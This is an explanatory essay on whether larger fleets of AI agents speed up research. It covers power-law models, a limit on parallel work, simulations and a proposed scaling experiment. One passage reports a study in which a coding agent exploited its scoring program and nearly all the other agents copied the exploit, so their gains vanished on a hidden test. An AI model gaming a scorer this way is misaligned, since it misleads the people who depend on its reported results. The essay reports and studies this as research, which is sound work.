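A company that runs 1,000 agents has to decide whether 10,000 would be worth the cost. If ten times the agents made ten times the progress, anyone with enough chips could speed up research almost without limit. If they made hardly any more progress, the company would do better to spend the money on a stronger model.

### Progress as a power of the number of researchers

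Economists face the same question about human researchers, and usually answer it with a simple formula:

progress per year = *c* × *N*^λ

Here *N* is the number of researchers, *c* is a constant, and λ is a power that is normally below one because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers make 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as much progress. A hundred times as many make 10 times as much, and a million times as many make 1,000 times as much. Each tenfold increase multiplies progress by about 3.2 however large the group already is, but each unit of progress then takes about 3.2 times as many researchers.

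The philosopher Toby Ord applied this formula to fleets of agents in an essay described in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026). Four agents working together needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to get the same result. Each therefore used half as many tokens as the single agent, so four running at once could in theory finish in half the time. That corresponds to a power of 0.5, because 4^0.5 is 2. Ord estimates that, in general, using ten times as many agents helps as much as giving one agent 3 to 5 times the tokens, which means a power between about 0.48 and 0.70.

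The power matters a great deal to forecasts of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, and so on ever faster. These forecasts also have to allow for ideas getting harder to find. A simple version is

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *N*^λ / *A*^β

where *A* is the quality of AI algorithms and β is how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more researchers, so *N* grows in step with *A*. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25. When *A* doubles, the extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 1.41 and the harder ideas divide it by 1.19, so growth becomes 19% faster and keeps accelerating. If β were 0.6, each doubling would slow growth by 7%. In this model, an explosion happens only if λ is larger than β.

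Trammell (2026) writes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the standard growth models for studying automated research assume a constant power of this kind. Trammell adds that in most models of AI improving itself, automation helps mainly by increasing the number of researchers. Ord had hoped to find a power low enough to make an explosion less likely, but concluded that this "appears to not be the case".

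### A limit on how many agents are useful at once

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, objects that the formula allows progress at any speed, given enough researchers. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to think of improvements, install them and test them, probably several times.

Trammell therefore adds *parallelization technology*, meaning whatever lets researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Examples include an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software for running teams of agents. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology. If today's tools can make use of 1,000 agents and λ is 0.5, going from 100 agents to 1,000 gives 3.2 times the progress, but going from 1,000 to 10,000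 adds nothing until the tools improve.

The invented task with five discoveries shows how misleading a constant power can be. In the version where each discovery needs two hours of checking that agents can't divide, a pooled fleet gets these results:

| Agents | Average hours to finish | Effect of the last tenfold increase | Power that would give this effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 | | |
| 10 | 60 | 8.5 times as fast | 0.93 |
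| 100 | 15 | 4 times as fast | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 1.4 times as fast | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 10.05 | 1.04 times as fast | 0.02 |

10,000 agents would need ten hours to finish, but someone who had tested only one agent and ten would predict six minutes. This is Amdahl's law again, and Trammell expects AI research to have the same problem because each training run contains steps that extra chips can't speed up. Agents also have to avoid duplicate plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work, and only a limited number can do this at once.

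What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast that limit rises. Trammell describes three cases:

1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the usual forecast still holds.
2. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
3. If it improves only fast enough to keep up ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

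Past data can't show which case applies. In the usual model, an explosion follows if algorithms have historically improved faster than the effort going into them has grown. Trammell's model also requires the limit on parallel work to rise quickly. Trammell thinks the limit has usually risen fast enough in the past, when a shortage of researchers was the bigger obstacle, but that is weak evidence about what would happen if the workforce suddenly grew a thousandfold.

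AI copies could well be easier to coordinate than people. New instances can start with the same weights and context, and they can exchange code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell expects that switching from human to AI researchers could greatly increase the number that can work together, but this gain would happen only once, and the limit on team size would then matter again. AI researchers also presumably won't leave to found rival companies. Their similarity is a disadvantage at present, just as a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell thinks further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

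Some evidence suggests that coordination is improving. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compares Cursor's older and newer fleets on building the database program SQLite from scratch. The newer fleets produced similar quality at a fraction of the cost because they were better coordinated. Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, admits wrongly expecting that people would need to design how agents work together, and now calls organising work "just one more thing AI can learn to do". If so, agents could help raise the limit on how many of them are useful. But Trammell points out that raising this limit is itself a research problem, with its own limits on parallel work, and the Cursor comparison shows only that costs fell, not that more agents became useful.

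Too many agents can also make results worse. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a test with groups of 4 to 128 agents on one synthetic task. Performance rose up to 16 agents and then fell. Trammell's model has no such decline because surplus researchers in it add nothing but do no harm. A different task or a better way of sharing would probably move the peak.

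### Whether more agents add ability or only speed

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents help much more with finishing tasks sooner than with solving harder ones. On harder problems, the gains from adding agents often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless agents get much better at dividing up those problems.

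Naam compares the gains measured in experiments with those assumed in forecasts of an intelligence explosion. One chart covers up to 100 agents, and another extends the curves to a billion, where the forecasts' gains are orders of magnitude larger than those extrapolated from experiments. The second chart counts each curve's gain from one agent to ten as one unit. At a billion agents, a curve that follows the square root of the number of agents reaches about 14,600 units, while one that rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase reaches only nine. A small disagreement about the curve's shape at 100 agents therefore becomes very large at a billion, and no experiment has come close to that size.

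The two kinds of curve can also describe the same fleet. Suppose an agent's test score rises by five points whenever it gets ten times the tokens, and having ten times the agents is equivalent to having 3.2 times the tokens. Each tenfold increase in agents then adds 2.5 points. Going from one agent to a billion would be equivalent to giving the one agent 31,600 times the tokens, but it would raise the score by only 22.5 points. Ord measures fleets in equivalent tokens and Naam asks how hard a problem they can solve, so they can both be right. An intelligence explosion depends on how quickly AI research advances, which neither measure shows directly.

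Naam also cites figures on research at OpenAI, where tokens per researcher rose 124-fold but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Fitting the formula to these figures gives a power of about 0.1. But the figures don't compare fleets of different sizes, and the number of experiments also depends on how many chips are available. The extra tokens may have gone into planning better experiments or into other work.

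METR offers an explanation for why extra copies might stop helping. It estimated that people working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. It then gave agents large budgets to do the same work. The best agents were better value than people for the first few thousand dollars at most, after which people were better value. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made significant ones.

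Even if an agent can outdo a person on a budget of $1,000, running it twice may not double the gain. METR's explanation is that agents may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run has fewer left to find. If so, a bigger fleet would find those improvements sooner and then get stuck, as Naam predicts. However, METR tested how agents' results change with spending, not with the number of agents.

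The economist Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, isn't sure the argument matters much while models keep improving so steadily. The search for security flaws described earlier supports his doubt. With the same arrangement, Anthropic's fleet of Mythos Preview agents found about 6.5 times as many flaws as its fleet of Opus 4.8 agents. Matching that would take 42 times as many Opus agents if λ were 0.5, and ten times as many even if λ were 0.8. But this is still consistent with Naam's main point, because the extra ability comes from a better model, not from more copies.

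Recent results in mathematics more directly challenge the idea that today's AI can't make breakthroughs on the hardest problems. OpenAI's fleet was running about 10,000 agents when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, a month after Naam's essay. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. These results show that current models can do extremely hard mathematics, but not how much the number of agents contributed, because nobody has published the same Navier–Stokes attempt with a tenth as many agents.

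Others expect groups of agents to become more important. *AI Colonies Are Coming* (Giansiracusa, 2026) argues that the frontier of AI is what many models can accomplish together. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that human-level general AI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more than any one model. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks returns could increase as people learn to coordinate agents, and cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example of agents achieving more together than separately. But there was no control group of agents working separately, so the attack can't settle the disagreement.

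Naam proposed his own test, with predictions about a natural experiment in data Anthropic had newly released. No result seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### A simulated search for better recipes

A simulation can show why adding agents might affect speed and ability differently. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a task as a graph of steps, where agents can start a step only after all the steps it depends on are finished. The graphs imitate a search for a better way to train a model. Each step tests a variation on an earlier training recipe, and some steps combine several recipes.

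A typical graph has about 723 steps in 17 layers. The deepest steps take ten times as long as the first one. A new recipe's value is the value of its best parent plus a random change. Near the start, about five in six variations beat their parent, but in the deepest layer only one in three does. Chai fitted parts of this design to two real searches, one for training a language model and one for training an image generator.

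In the standard arrangement, a coordinator starts a new agent on an available step whenever an existing agent has run out of steps it can do. Chai measures *coverage*, the share of steps the agents have finished, and the *best score*, the value of the best recipe they have found.

Chai's formulas imply that coverage and the best score depend on different parts of the graph. About half of the steps are in the first six layers, where many agents can work side by side, so a fleet can quickly reach 50% coverage. But the best recipe in a graph of this size is typically 94% of the way down, and agents can reach it only by completing a long chain of steps in order. The last two layers contain only about nine steps. Extra agents can therefore raise coverage a lot while adding little to the best score.

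The chain also limits how fast any fleet can finish. If the first step takes one unit of time, one agent would need about 3,000 units to complete a typical graph. A chain with one step in every layer takes about 94 units, so even an unlimited number of agents could finish only about 30 times as fast as one.

Chai also simulates recursive and adaptive fleets, and argues that under suitable conditions a simulation can roughly predict which structure is best. The best structure likely depends on the goal. To finish one graph quickly, an operator should add agents until they start running out of available steps. Several separate attempts may be better for finding the best recipe, because each attempt explores a different graph and some graphs are more promising.

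On Chai's scale, the best recipe in a typical graph scores about 0.83, and only one graph in six has a recipe that scores 0.95 or more. A fleet that puts every agent on one graph is limited to the recipes in that graph. With four separate graphs, the chance that at least one contains a recipe scoring 0.95 or more is 52%, and with ten it is 84%. Each graph needs its own agents, but once it has as many as it can use, adding more would achieve nothing. That favours several groups that each pool what they learn over one huge group. OpenAI also organised its agents for Navier–Stokes into several such groups.

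The simulation's main weakness is that its whole graph is fixed before the agents start. An agent can't invent a shortcut that makes ten layers unnecessary, but a conceptual breakthrough might do that. The simulation is therefore a better guide to steady improvement than to the breakthroughs that Naam and his critics disagree about.

### An experiment to measure the curve

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents one clear research problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period to see how it changes with group size. Google's scaling study, published in a journal as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), can't show this because its teams were too small.

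The experiment has to separate two causes of diminishing returns. Agents may get in each other's way, or they may have found the easy improvements already. A large fleet uses up the easy improvements sooner, so its progress could slow down even if its agents cooperate perfectly. One solution is to compare how long fleets of different sizes take to reach the same result. If one agent needs 100 hours to reach a certain training speed and a fleet of ten needs 30, the fleet made the same improvement 3.3 times as fast.

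A full version could work as follows:

1. Run fleets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents for the same number of hours, with the same model and starting recipe.
2. Give every agent the same number of chips. If all the fleets had the same total, agents in the large ones would spend their time waiting to run experiments.
3. Run each fleet of more than one agent in three versions, with no sharing, with everything shared, and with each agent seeing the work of only a few others.
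4. Repeat every version several times, and retest the best recipes on runs that the agents had no part in.

*Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely* (Bakker, 2026) is the reason for including the version with limited sharing. Bakker had 32 coding agents work on a hard optimisation problem and changed only whose work each agent could see. When every agent could see all the others' work, more than half of them settled on versions of one program in about half the time it took in a sparse network, where each agent could see the work of only a few others. Once one agent found a way to exploit the scoring program, nearly all the others copied it, and over 90% of their late gains disappeared on a hidden test.

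Fleets whose agents could each see only three or six others kept improving after the fully visible fleets stalled, and from then on gained 5 to 16 times as much on the hidden test. Bakker ran each version only three or four times, so the exact ratio is uncertain. A researcher who compared only full sharing with no sharing might conclude that pooling fails in large fleets, when the problem is that all the agents are copying the same program.

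Retesting matters more as fleets grow because a larger fleet has more chances to get a lucky score. If no agent made a real improvement and scores varied randomly, the best of ten agents would look 1.5 standard deviations better than the starting recipe, and the best of 1,000 would look 3.2 standard deviations better. METR found that noise made its agents' progress look larger than it was.

Bakker's agents each wrote about a million output tokens. Five repeats of every version would need about 16,700 agents, which at that rate would write 16.7 billion output tokens and cost around $830,000 at Claude Fable 5's price. Running the training experiments would probably cost more, since they made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's runs, although METR says its setup was inefficient. The total could therefore be several million dollars, about as much as the Navier–Stokes effort would have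 cost at public prices. Stopping at 100 agents would cost a tenth as much but would leave out the fleet sizes that matter most to forecasts.

Plotting speed against the number of agents on logarithmic scales would test the usual model. A straight line would mean that speed grows as a constant power of the number of agents, and its slope would be λ. A line that flattens would support Trammell's limit, and repeating the experiment with better coordination software would show whether the limit moves. The gap between the lines for fleets with and without sharing would measure how much pooling adds at each fleet size. If larger fleets reached the same recipes sooner but never found better ones, Naam would be right about this problem.
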